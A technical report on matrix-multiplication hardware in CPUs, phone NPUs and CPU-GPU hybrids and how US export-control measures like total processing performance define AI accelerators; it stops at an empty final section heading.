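# AI computing inside CPUs, phone chips and CPU-GPU hybrids, and what it does to the definition of an AI accelerator

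## Background: AI arithmetic, chip types and the stages of manufacture

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to run AI computations at scale. The standard example is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor that went on sale in 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade body, uses the term loosely for the high-performance chips that benefit advanced AI applications (SIA, 2025). That definition is good enough for most purposes, but not for a government that wants to restrict accelerators and leave other chips alone, because many other chips now have circuitry for the kind of arithmetic an H100 performs. They include server processors such as Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, the main processor of any current flagship phone, desktop chips such as Apple's M3 Ultra, and products that join a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor, such as AMD's MI300A and Nvidia's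 Grace Hopper. Whether a rule can distinguish accelerators from other chips, ideally during manufacture, depends on what this arithmetic is, how engineers measure it and who can see what at each stage of production.

### Multiplying matrices

A neural network is a long series of layers, and most of the computation in a typical layer is multiplying two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. One matrix holds the layer's weights, the numbers set during training. The other holds the layer's inputs, such as numbers that represent the words of a question. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 book *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

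To multiply two matrices, one takes each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds up the products. With weights of (1, 2) and (3, 4) in the two rows, and inputs of (5, 7) and (6, 8) in the two columns, the result has four entries:

| | Inputs (5, 7) | Inputs (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 2) | 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 | 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| Weights (3, 4) | 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 | 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 |

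Hardware computes each entry step by step. For the first entry, it starts a running total at 0, adds 1×5 to get 5, then adds 2×7 to get 19. Each step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to the running total, is called a multiply-accumulate. Engineers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the eight in this example count as 16 operations.

Multiplying a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns takes M × N × K multiply-accumulates, according to Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. For two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, that is about 550 billion multiply-accumulates, or 1.1 trillion individual operations. The work is manageable because no entry of the result depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute many entries at once.

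An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies single numbers or short rows of them, while a matrix engine multiplies and adds whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. Nvidia's matrix engines, called tensor cores, operate on small blocks, such as 4×4, according to Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*. Multiplying two 4×4 blocks takes 64 multiply-accumulates.

### Peak speed, precision and memory

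The peak throughput of a chip follows from three numbers:

peak throughput = operations per cycle in each unit × number of units × clock rate

The reference page *peak FLOPS* calculates the H100's peak speed. Each tensor core performs 512 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, or 1,024 operations. The chip has 528 tensor cores and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. The product is about 989 trillion operations per second.

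The datasheet from Nvidia (2024) gives a larger figure of 1,979 trillion for the same arithmetic. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a set pattern. Without sparsity, according to a footnote, the figure is half as large. This lower, "dense" figure is the one that matters for regulation.

Throughput also depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. A multiplier for short numbers takes up less silicon than one for long numbers, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Neural networks tolerate short numbers well. When the H100 switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, its throughput doubles and the numbers take half the storage. At 64 bits, which many scientific simulations need, its tensor cores perform only 67 trillion operations per second. Newer hardware can use even shorter numbers. The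 cloud company Verda lists a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs at 180 quadrillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 360 with 8-bit and 1,080 with 4-bit. An advertised figure in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) therefore means little unless the precision is known.

Real programs run below a chip's peak speed. An H100 usually reaches 80 to 85 per cent of its peak at best, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, and often much less, because the chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Chips can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so the total time is roughly that of the slower task, according to *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec. If fetching takes longer, the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data.

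The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and its peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second, so it has to perform about 295 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its tensor cores busy. When a language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) for one user, it uses each 16-bit weight for one multiply-accumulate. That is two operations on two bytes, or one operation per byte, so the H100 runs at around 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of one per cent of its peak. If the chip processes about 300 tokens at once, it uses each weight it fetches for all of them, which is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Nvidia makes the same comparison for a single layer of moderate size, giving 1 operation per byte with one input and 315 with a batch of 512.

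So chatbot operators process many users' requests together. Training works through large batches of text, so it uses peak arithmetic better than a single conversation does. For the same reason, two chips with the same peak can perform very differently in practice, and a definition based only on peak arithmetic does not capture that difference.

### Types of processor

A CPU, or central processing unit, runs the operating system and ordinary programs. It has from a handful to more than a hundred cores, each of which can run one sequence of instructions quickly, whatever the instructions are. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Because memory is slow, the GPU keeps many threads of work open and switches to another whenever one has to wait for data.

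GPUs began as hardware for drawing images, and the name is still used for chips that hardly do this any more. Only two of the H100's 66 clusters of computing units can run graphics programs, according to Nvidia's white paper introducing the chip.

An NPU, or neural processing unit, is a low-power block for AI arithmetic inside a phone or laptop processor. It is normally sold only as part of a system-on-chip, a single chip that also holds a CPU, a GPU and blocks for jobs such as processing camera images.

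In practice, a data-centre accelerator differs from all of these partly in raw throughput, but what surrounds its arithmetic units matters about as much. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) quotes a description of the modern AI GPU as a set of cores specialised in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory. That memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor inside its package. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. *Roofline*, a chapter in an independent guide to Apple's NPU, the Neural Engine, gives a measured memory bandwidth of about 85 billion bytes per second, roughly one-fortieth of the H100's.

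The speed of the links between chips also matters, because the largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so many chips share the work and exchange partial results. The H100's dedicated connection to other GPUs, NVLink, carries 900 billion bytes per second, compared with 128 billion for PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a server. How To Scale Your Model works through a case in which two chips, each capable of 197 trillion operations per second, split a matrix multiplication along the dimension that the two matrices share, then swap their partial sums over a link of 45 billion bytes per second. Calculating takes longer than swapping only if that dimension exceeds about 8,750. Below that, the link limits the speed, and faster arithmetic does not help.

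### From design file to finished module

Nvidia designs the H100 but has no factory to make it. Its engineers produce a design file that describes the pattern of every layer of the chip, and a foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the chip from that file. TSMC prints the pattern many times on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and each copy is called a die. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for about sixty H100 dies.

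*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the most detailed official account of what each company can observe. A foundry already knows the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology) it is using, the area of the die and how many wafers it has made. Performance is harder for it to determine. The foundry has the design file, but its contract with the designer may forbid it to analyse the file, and even when analysis is allowed, it is hard to judge from the file how fast the chip will be.

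It can estimate the number of transistors without opening anything, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the approximate count as the die's area multiplied by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. The count depends only on the factory's technology and the size of the die, so a designer can't lower it by describing the product differently.

Dies with the same design can become different products. The full H100 design contains 144 computing units, and Nvidia sells one version with 132 of them enabled and another with 114. Designers commonly disable units so that they can sell dies with small defects. This makes it harder to measure chips at the foundry, because dies with the same pattern end up as products with different speeds.

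The next stage is packaging, in which a packager cuts the wafer into dies, mounts them on a base with electrical contacts and tests the result. The foundry may do this itself, or the designer may hire an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT). The H100 uses a TSMC technique called CoWoS, which places the GPU die and its stacks of HBM side by side on a connecting layer called the interposer, as described in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. The packager can see how many dies go into one product and whether HBM goes in with them, which can't be seen from the wafer. If the foundry and the packager are separate companies, neither has all the information about the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that a customer could therefore order modest dies from a foundry and have another company combine them into a powerful package.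 The two firms have to share information to work out the package's transistor count.

Finally, an assembler mounts the package and its power supply on a circuit board to make a module, and four or eight H100 modules go into a server. Anyone with access can then easily measure the chip's speed by running a program and timing it, but the chip has already left the foundry and the packager.

### Total processing performance and performance density

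US export rules rely on two measures of a chip's power, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set out in their present form:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate for dense matrices, in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. Multiplying it by 2 converts multiply-accumulates into operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the dense figure on a datasheet. For the H100, that figure is about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

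The formula multiplies speed by bit length to offset the gain from lower precision. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, but the multiplier is half as large, so the TPP is the same. This works only if halving the bits doubles the speed. On the newer GPUs in Verda's list, going from 8 bits to 4 triples the speed. The TPP of one GPU works out at about 40,000 with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers but 60,000 with 4-bit ones, and the rules count the highest value.

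In a mixed chip such as a system-on-chip, the CPU, GPU and NPU all count toward a single total, whatever the maker calls the product.

The applicable die area covers logic dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface and are used in all the most advanced processes. Stacks of HBM do not count, because they are memory. For the H100, 15,800 divided by 814 gives a performance density of about 19.4. The second measure is useful because cutting a large chip into four small ones would leave each with a quarter of the TPP but the same performance density.

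Neither formula includes memory bandwidth or the links between chips, though both strongly affect real speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) partly addressed this in January 2026 with a rule on licences for China that limited total memory bandwidth as well as TPP. TPP remains the basic unit, and exporters still had to state it on licence applications for AI chips in August 2026, as a copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile shows.

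### Why count accelerators at the factory

The United States wants oversight of chip production to keep powerful chips from reaching China through intermediaries who misdescribe their orders. Such oversight could also help verify international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Part of the task is to make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre. If inspectors know how many accelerators the factories have produced, they can compare that number with the chips in declared data centres, and a large gap would be a warning. The same count could also be used to enforce a cap. Few foundries can make such chips, so there are few places to watch. The Bureau of Industry and Security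 gave this as a reason for requiring foundries to report quarterly on the advanced chips they make for certain customers, with product names and quantities. But foundries must first know which wafers to count. Counting every chip with a matrix engine would include phone chips, while excluding every chip that contains a CPU would leave out AMD's MI300A along with the phone chips.

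## Matrix engines inside CPU cores

A matrix engine in a CPU core is a block of multipliers that the core operates with its own instructions. Intel's version, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), is in every core of its 4th and 5th generation Xeon server processors and of the Xeon 6 models with performance cores, including the 128-core Xeon 6980P.

CPUs could multiply matrices before AMX, but more slowly. Vector instructions such as Intel's AVX-512 work on 512-bit registers, enough for one row of 64 numbers of 8 bits each. One instruction multiplies two rows number by number, so a program needs many such instructions to compute a matrix product. An AMX instruction multiplies two whole blocks of numbers to produce a third.

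AMX also differs from a separate accelerator such as a GPU or an NPU, which runs its own programs, receives work from the CPU through a driver and returns the results. AMX instructions sit among the ordinary instructions of a CPU program and use the core's own caches and memory. Intel still calls AMX a "built-in accelerator", so product-page wording doesn't help decide which chips are AI accelerators. Software doesn't cleanly separate AMX from other accelerators either. Intel's guide to its matrix hardware describes joint matrix, a programming interface that lets the same code use AMX in a Xeon, the matrix engines in Intel's GPUs or the tensor cores in Nvidia's.

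### How AMX multiplies two blocks

Each core has eight tile registers, and each tile holds up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, or 1,024 bytes in all. A row has room for 64 numbers at 8 bits, 32 at 16 bits or 16 at 32 bits. Next to the tiles is the tile multiply unit, which does the arithmetic. Intel's *Code Sample* takes programmers through one multiplication of 8-bit numbers. The program first has to request permission from the operating system, because the tiles hold so much data that Linux may not enable them automatically. Then come four steps:

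1. **Configure.** The program loads a 64-byte description of how many rows each tile has and how long they are. This is slow, at about 204 clock cycles according to OmoriYu (2025), in *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*, so programs do it once and keep the settings.
2. **Load.** The core fills one tile with a block of 16 × 64 inputs, another with a block of 64 × 16 weights and a third with the 16 × 16 running totals. The totals are 32-bit numbers, so all three blocks come to exactly 1,024 bytes. The hardware reads only along rows, so the program has to rearrange the second block in memory beforehand.
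3. **Multiply.** One instruction multiplies the first two blocks and adds the result to the totals.
4. **Store.** The core writes the totals back to memory. With larger matrices, the program repeats the loading and multiplying many times before it stores anything.

The multiplication takes 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 multiply-accumulates. The unit can start a new multiplication every 16 cycles, so its peak rate is 1,024 multiply-accumulates, or 2,048 operations, per cycle. Intel's *Performance Index* also gives 2,048 for a core with AMX, compared with 256 for a core using vector instructions. With 16-bit numbers, a row holds half as many values, so the rate halves to 1,024 operations per cycle.

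Each multiplication takes 52 cycles from start to finish, so a program that waited for one to end before starting the next would reach less than a third of the unit's peak throughput. The core can start a tile load every 8 cycles, so two loads per multiplication would use up the full 16 cycles. *HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two tiles for inputs, two for weights and four for totals. Each loaded tile then serves two multiplications, and four independent multiplications can overlap.

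A 36-core Xeon running at 2 billion cycles per second has a peak of 1,024 × 36 × 2 billion, or 73.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second. OmoriYu gets 195 trillion for a 56-core chip by assuming 3.4 billion cycles per second, which is high for a server processor with every core busy. *CoX-MoE* (2026) puts the peak of a Sapphire Rapids chip, the first generation with AMX, at about 144 trillion, compared with 18 trillion for AVX-512.

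By the same calculation, the 128 cores of the Xeon 6980P would reach 262 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 524 trillion at 8 bits if they ran at 2 billion cycles per second. Each figure is a little over a quarter of an H100's dense peak at the same precision. The corresponding TPP is about 4,200, but it would be 6,300 at 3 billion cycles per second, so the assumed clock rate affects how the chip compares with export thresholds.

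### Arm, Apple and IBM

Arm designs CPU cores and instruction sets that other companies build into their chips. Its Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) also uses tiles, but fills them by adding up outer products. An outer product multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another. The worked example in the background used the weights (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the inputs (5, 7) and (6, 8). For these numbers, the first outer product combines the first column of the weight matrix, (1, 3), with the first row of the input matrix, (5, 6), and gives 5, 6, 15 and 18. The second combines (2, 4) with (7, 8) and gives 14, 16, 28 and 32. Adding the two sets entry by entry gives 19, 22, 43 and 50, the same answer as before.

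Two vectors of 16 numbers produce 256 products, so the hardware does a lot of arithmetic on each number it loads. In a later explanation of SME, Arm cites the reduced memory traffic as a benefit of the design.

Apple supported SME before Arm's own cores did. Its M4, announced in 2024, has an SME unit, and *Hello SME! Generating Fast Matrix Multiplication Kernels Using the Scalable Matrix Extension* (2024) measured the unit's speed with small test programs. Earlier generations of Apple chips, including the M3 Ultra, have Apple's own matrix unit, which is also called AMX but is unrelated to Intel's. Programmers usually use this older unit through Apple's Accelerate library, though Zhou, in a 2025 MIT thesis, wrote matrix code for it that ran faster than Accelerate.

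The first Arm-designed cores with SME2, the second version of the extension, were the C1 series for phones, according to XPU.pub's *Arm Reveals Lumex IP for Mobile Clients*. They came out in September 2025. Arm advertises up to five times faster AI performance with SME2, according to CNX Software's *Arm introduces Lumex platform with SME2-enabled C1 CPU for Edge AI* (2025), but this is Arm's own best-case figure. The 2026 successor, the C2, can have two SME2 units per cluster of cores, up from one in the C1, Android Authority reports.

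Sharing units this way makes throughput harder to work out from a specification sheet. In the Apple M4 Pro tested in *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* (2025), each cluster of five performance cores shares one SME unit. A Xeon's matrix throughput grows with every core, while an Arm chip's depends on how many clusters it has and how many units each cluster has. IBM's Power processors also have a matrix extension, the Matrix-Multiply Assist, and IBM shares the hardware among cores too, according to XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026).

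### A common extension for Intel and AMD

AMD does not yet have an equivalent of AMX. In October 2024 it set up an advisory group with Intel to keep their processors compatible, and AMD (2025) reported a year later that the group was agreeing on common features. One of these is ACE (AI Compute Extensions), and the two companies have since published its full specification. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* expects the first hardware in AMD's Zen 7 cores, and in July 2026 an AMD engineer, Gopalasubramanian (2026), in *[X86] Add ACE v1 (AI Compute Extensions) support*, posted code that prepares the LLVM compiler for ACE. That same month, Chips and Cheese's *Is x86 ready to ACE it?* still described Intel's existing multiply unit as the only one of its kind in hardware.

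ACE keeps the tiles of AMX but takes its inputs from the ordinary vector registers. With 8-bit numbers, each register holds 16 groups of four. One instruction takes two registers and pairs every group in the first with every group in the second. For each pair of groups, it multiplies the corresponding numbers, adds the four products, and puts the sum in a 16 × 16 tile. The instruction therefore performs 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 multiply-accumulates.

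The specification doesn't fix how quickly the hardware must compute a tile. A chip that computed the whole tile in one cycle would match AMX. A chip that computed one row per cycle would do 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle, a sixteenth as many, but could reuse its vector multipliers. XPU.pub expects designers to choose the slower version, because the program has to move results out of the tile row by row anyway. Both chips would support the same matrix instructions, so a rule based only on whether a CPU has such instructions would treat them alike.

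| Extension | Processors of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intel AMX | Xeon 6 with performance cores |
| Apple's own AMX | M3 Ultra |
| Arm SME and SME2 | Apple M4 family, Arm C1 (2025) and C2 (2026) cores for phones |
| IBM Matrix-Multiply Assist | Power processors |
| ACE | None as of July 2026 |

These extensions are also gaining features that were once specific to data-centre GPUs. ACE includes 4-bit numbers with shared scaling factors. Intel plans to support 8-bit floating-point multiplication in Diamond Rapids, a Xeon generation that was not yet available in August 2025. *ARM SME Introduction* describes a revision that doubles throughput by skipping zeros in a fixed pattern, much as the H100 does. A definition of an accelerator based on any of these features would soon be out of date.

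### Why designers add them, and what they cost in area

Intel's case is mostly that customers who already own Xeon servers can run AI on them without buying and managing extra hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* adds that small models, and requests from a single user who wants a quick answer, can do better on the CPU because the data doesn't have to travel to a GPU and back. Many machines have no GPU worth using anyway. Server CPUs can also address a terabyte or more of ordinary memory. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this memory costs about $3 per gigabyte, compared with $30 for HBM.

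A matrix engine takes up silicon that sits idle when the program has no matrices to multiply. XPU.pub puts an AMX unit at 12 per cent of a core's area, counting the core's two nearest caches. About a quarter of that is tile storage and the rest is multipliers. ACE should take only about 3 per cent. XPU.pub thinks Intel and AMD have given ACE too little area, and that one large shared unit would serve the cores better than many small ones, since several cores seldom need a matrix unit at the same moment. In either design, the matrix engine is a small part of a chip that is mostly for other work, unlike an H100, which is built for matrix arithmetic.

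### Language models on a CPU alone

Whether AMX speeds up a language model depends on how many tokens the CPU processes at once. The 36-core Xeon with a peak of 73.7 trillion operations per second reads about 220 billion bytes per second from memory, so its matrix units need about 335 operations per byte to stay busy, compared with 295 for the H100. AMX raises the CPU's computing speed, but most CPUs lack the HBM that supplies data to GPUs like the H100. Generating text for a single user requires only one operation per byte, which vector instructions can easily handle without AMX.

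Tests confirm this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared the same Intel software with and without AMX, using 16-bit numbers. The gain from AMX was 1 to 4 per cent at small batch sizes and hundreds of per cent at large ones. In *SparAMX* (2025), a project with Intel researchers, AbouElhamayed, Dotzel and colleagues tried to speed up generation for a single user by removing some of a model's weights, which leaves less to fetch. Generation was 1.42 times as fast as with the standard PyTorch software.

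Large batches give higher totals. *Inference Performance Optimization for Large Language Models on CPUs* (2024) reports that one Xeon 8563C produced 797 tokens per second with Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, while handling 256 requests at once. Doubling the batch to 512 raised the total only to 854 tokens per second, so each request's share fell from about 3 tokens per second to less than 2. At two operations per weight, 854 tokens per second is about 12 trillion operations per second, or about 1 per cent of an H100's peak.

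*Inference Acceleration for Large Language Models on CPUs* (2024) reports 668 tokens per second from StarCoder 3B, a code-generation model, on two Xeon Gold 6538N processors that drew 410 watts. That speed is useful for a company with a small model and idle servers. But StarCoder 3B is tiny by 2026 standards, and the largest open models would run far more slowly on the same machines.

### Splitting a model between CPU and GPU

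CPUs contribute more to large models when they share the work with a GPU. This division of work suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion weights. A small routing network in each of its expert layers picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. At 16 bits, the weights take up about 1.3 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 17 H100s, but most of them are unused at any given moment.

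*KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts 654 billion of these weights in the memory of a server with two 36-core Xeons, and 17 billion on a single Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes. In each layer, the GPU computes attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, and runs the routing network. The CPUs then compute the chosen experts while the GPU computes another expert that every token uses. The system adds the two results and goes on to the next layer. Only intermediate results cross the link between CPU and GPU, which is too slow to carry the experts' weights for every token.

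With PyTorch and Intel's own library, the AMX units in one processor reached 5.4 trillion operations per second on DeepSeek's expert layers, 7 per cent of their peak. Chen and colleagues rearranged the weights in memory to match the tiles and reached 21.3 trillion, or 29 per cent. They also found that AVX-512 was faster than AMX when an expert had four tokens or fewer to process, because AMX then processes mostly empty tiles. Their system therefore uses AMX for the prompt, when thousands of tokens are processed together, and AVX-512 to generate the answer token by token.

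With one user and full 16-bit weights, KTransformers generated 5.87 tokens per second, compared with 4.68 for earlier software. Chen and colleagues then let some experts finish one layer late so that the CPUs no longer had to wait for the GPU, which raised the speed by another third with little loss of accuracy. Compressing the weights to 4 bits helps more, because there is less data to fetch. Wang and colleagues quote about 16 tokens per second for KTransformers with 4-bit weights, and just over 500 for reading a prompt. They assume that users of a cloud service expect at least 20 tokens per second.

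KTransformers was in use on hundreds of machines in 2025, by its makers' count. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes adding KTransformers to SGLang, a widely used system for serving language models.

Later work raises doubts about how much the matrix engine contributes. Wang and colleagues designed a system without AMX for cheaper servers with processors such as AMD's EPYC 9355, which has no matrix engine. During prompt processing, they stream the experts' weights through the GPU, which does the arithmetic. A single consumer GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090, then processes up to 1,200 tokens per second, more than twice as many as KTransformers. They generate the answer using AVX-512 on the CPUs, at 28 tokens per second with 4-bit weights and 21.5 with DeepSeek's original 8-bit weights. The comparison with KTransformers is rough because the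 two projects used different hardware.

Yang and colleagues, who published in October 2026, report more favourable results for AMX. They used it even for single tokens and beat KTransformers by 22 per cent on average when generating text, so the finding that AVX-512 is faster on small jobs may have been partly due to software. However, their code was using up to 96 per cent of the processor's measured memory bandwidth, so faster arithmetic could add little. On long prompts, arithmetic speed was the limit instead. With a 32,000-token prompt for Qwen2-57B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, their system read 1,188 tokens per second with the experts on the CPUs and 2,085 with some of that work scheduled on the GPU, an Nvidia A6000.

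If a GPU is available, AMX is most useful when there are enough tokens to fill its tiles but too few to justify sending the weights to the GPU.

### The distance to a data-centre GPU

On paper, the largest Xeon can do roughly a quarter as much arithmetic per second as an H100, but the measured gap is much wider. *DualPace* (2026) quotes tests in which AMX reached 20 trillion operations per second on a Sapphire Rapids chip and 40 trillion on Granite Rapids, the generation of the 6980P. An H100 at 80 per cent of its peak performs about 790 trillion, or 20 to 40 times as many. The H100 also reads its memory about 15 times as fast as the 36-core Xeon does. In *DualPace*'s own tests, even an RTX 4090, a gaming card, was about ten times as fast as a 12-core Xeon with AMX and nearly a hundred times as fast as the same chip with AVX-512.

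The gap matters most for training, which requires a lot of arithmetic. The KTransformers documentation gives a speed of about 40 tokens per second for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a system that combines CPUs with 70 gigabytes of GPU memory. The method, LoRA, is a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. At that speed, a billion tokens would take more than nine months, and developers train large models from scratch on trillions.

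## Neural processing units in phones and laptops

Unlike the matrix engines in CPU cores, a neural processing unit (NPU) is a separate block of a phone or laptop chip, and it can run all or a large part of a neural network by itself. Phone makers first added NPUs for jobs such as recognising faces and processing photographs, which have to run many times a day without draining the battery. They now promote NPUs for language models too.

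### How an NPU works

An NPU consists of an array of multiply-accumulate units, a few megabytes of local memory, and circuits that copy data between that memory and the phone's main memory. Most neural networks repeat the same operations in the same order whatever their inputs are, so a compiler can plan every copy before the network runs. A layer then goes like this:

1. The copying circuits bring a block of weights and a block of inputs into local memory.
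2. The array multiplies the blocks and adds the products to running totals.
3. Meanwhile, the copying circuits fetch the next blocks, so that the array doesn't have to wait.
4. When the totals are complete, the NPU rounds them and keeps them for the next layer, or sends them to main memory if they don't fit.

A CPU has circuits that control what stays in its caches while a program runs, and others that decode every instruction. An NPU omits most of these, which saves silicon and energy, but it performs poorly on programs whose next step depends on an earlier result and on matrices whose size keeps changing.

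Using numbers with fewer bits saves more energy and space. Phones usually store each of a language model's weights in 8 or 4 bits. In one common 8-bit format, each block of 32 weights shares a 16-bit scaling factor, and the hardware multiplies the stored integers by this factor to recover approximate weights. The inputs to each layer often stay at 16 bits, because rounding them can harm the model's output more than rounding the weights does.

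### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple has put a Neural Engine in every iPhone processor since the A11 of 2017 and every Mac processor since the M1 of 2020. Apple publishes almost nothing about the design, so the fullest account comes from an outsider. In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) reverse-engineered the software that controls the engine and timed test programs on real chips.

The engine multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the running total in a wider format. Bryngelson showed this by having it add 16,000 ones, which gave an exact answer. A 16-bit total would have stuck at about 2,000, where the gap between representable numbers is too wide for adding 1 to change the total. The engine expands 8-bit and 4-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying them, so shorter weights reduce the data it has to fetch but don't speed up the multiplications. On the M1, it ran 2.37 times as fast with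 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

Apple's compiler controls what stays in the Neural Engine's local memory. On the M1, it has to split any matrix larger than 2 megabytes and stream the pieces from main memory; on the M5, the limit is about 4.7 megabytes. The finished program is a fixed sequence of data copies and multiplications, so the compiler writes out the contents of a ten-pass loop ten times, and a loop that runs until a result is good enough can't run on the engine. Each call is also slow to start. A tiny test network took about 190 microseconds to run, and about 98 per cent of that was overhead.

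Even the number of cores depends on who counts. Apple advertises 16 for the M1, while its own compiler divides work among four.

### Qualcomm's Hexagon

Qualcomm's NPU, the Hexagon, is part of the Snapdragon chips in many Android phones and some laptops. It resembles a small computer more than Apple's engine does. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) describes six to eight threads that run ordinary control instructions, a set of vector units, and a matrix unit that accepts 4-, 8- or 16-bit numbers. They share 8 megabytes of local memory. The matrix unit can read only from that memory, so every weight it uses must first be loaded there.

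The matrix unit works on tiles of 32 × 32 numbers, according to *T-MAN* (2025). Multiplying two such tiles takes 32,768 multiply-accumulates, twice as many as one AMX instruction performs. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) finds that the later of two versions of Qualcomm's design has six vector units instead of four, but still one matrix unit and the same 8 megabytes of memory.

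The number of tokens determines which unit is useful, as it does with AMX and AVX-512 in a Xeon. On the Snapdragon 8 Elite, a 2024 flagship phone chip, the matrix unit processes the prompt and the vector units normally generate the answer, according to *Tandem* (2026).

### Advertised speed since 2017

| Year | Chip | Advertised TOPS | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Apple A11 | 0.6 | Not stated |
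| 2018 | Apple A12 | 5 | Not stated |
| 2020 | Apple A14 and M1 | 11 | Not stated, probably 16-bit |
| 2022 | Apple A16 | 17 | Not stated, probably 16-bit |
| 2023 | Apple M3 | 18 | Not stated, probably 16-bit |
| 2023 | Apple A17 Pro | 35 | Not stated, probably 8-bit |
| 2024 | Apple M4 | 38 | 8-bit |
| 2025 | Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme (laptops) | 80 | Probably 8-bit |
| 2026 | Apple A20 Pro and M6 | None published | None published |

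Apple released its 2023 phone and laptop chips within weeks of each other, but the phone chip has nearly twice the rating. The most likely explanation is that Apple had started to count 8-bit operations for the phone chip. Measurements support this. Bryngelson measured about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an M1-generation chip, close to the advertised 11 trillion. For the M4, *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) cites a measured 19 trillion at 16 bits, half the advertised 38 trillion. The 16-bit gain from M1 to M4 is therefore about 1.7-fold, compared with the 3.5-fold gain in the advertised figures.

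Probably no program can reach the advertised 38 trillion operations per second. Kumaresan accepts the earlier finding that 8-bit weights reduce memory traffic but don't speed up the arithmetic. Bryngelson found signs of a double-speed 8-bit mode in Apple's compiler, but the available software didn't use it. The circuits may therefore be capable of that speed even though developers can't get it.

Recent phone chips have no official TOPS figure. Apple (2026) promises "double the AI processing power" for the A20 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, compared with the A19 Pro. If the A19 Pro is at least as fast as the A17 Pro, the A20 Pro should reach 70 TOPS or more at 8 bits. Qualcomm says only that the NPU in the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 is 37 per cent faster than the previous one. The analyst firm Jon Peddie Research expected 100 TOPS from that chip, without giving a precision. In working code,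 the Snapdragon's matrix unit has reached 17 TOPS with 16-bit arithmetic. Even if each halving of precision doubled the speed, it would reach 68 TOPS at 4 bits.

Microsoft uses these ratings to decide which PCs can carry its Copilot+ label, which marks machines that can run certain Windows AI features locally. Since 2024, a PC has needed an NPU of at least 40 TOPS to qualify. Chip makers meet this requirement with 8-bit figures, so an NPU that just qualifies might do only 20 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Only the NPU's rating counts, so a desktop with a powerful Nvidia graphics card and no NPU doesn't qualify, although it can do far more AI arithmetic than a thin laptop that qualifies.

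TOPS ratings are a rough guide to speed, even between NPUs. Notebookcheck's *Hexagon NPU 6 in the Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme* reports that the 80-TOPS Hexagon is up to 95 per cent faster than Apple's M4 and 122 per cent faster than Intel's Lunar Lake. Going by TOPS, the lead over the M4 should be larger, because the M4's NPU has a lower rating than Lunar Lake's, which Intel puts at 48.

### Matrix engines in Apple's GPUs

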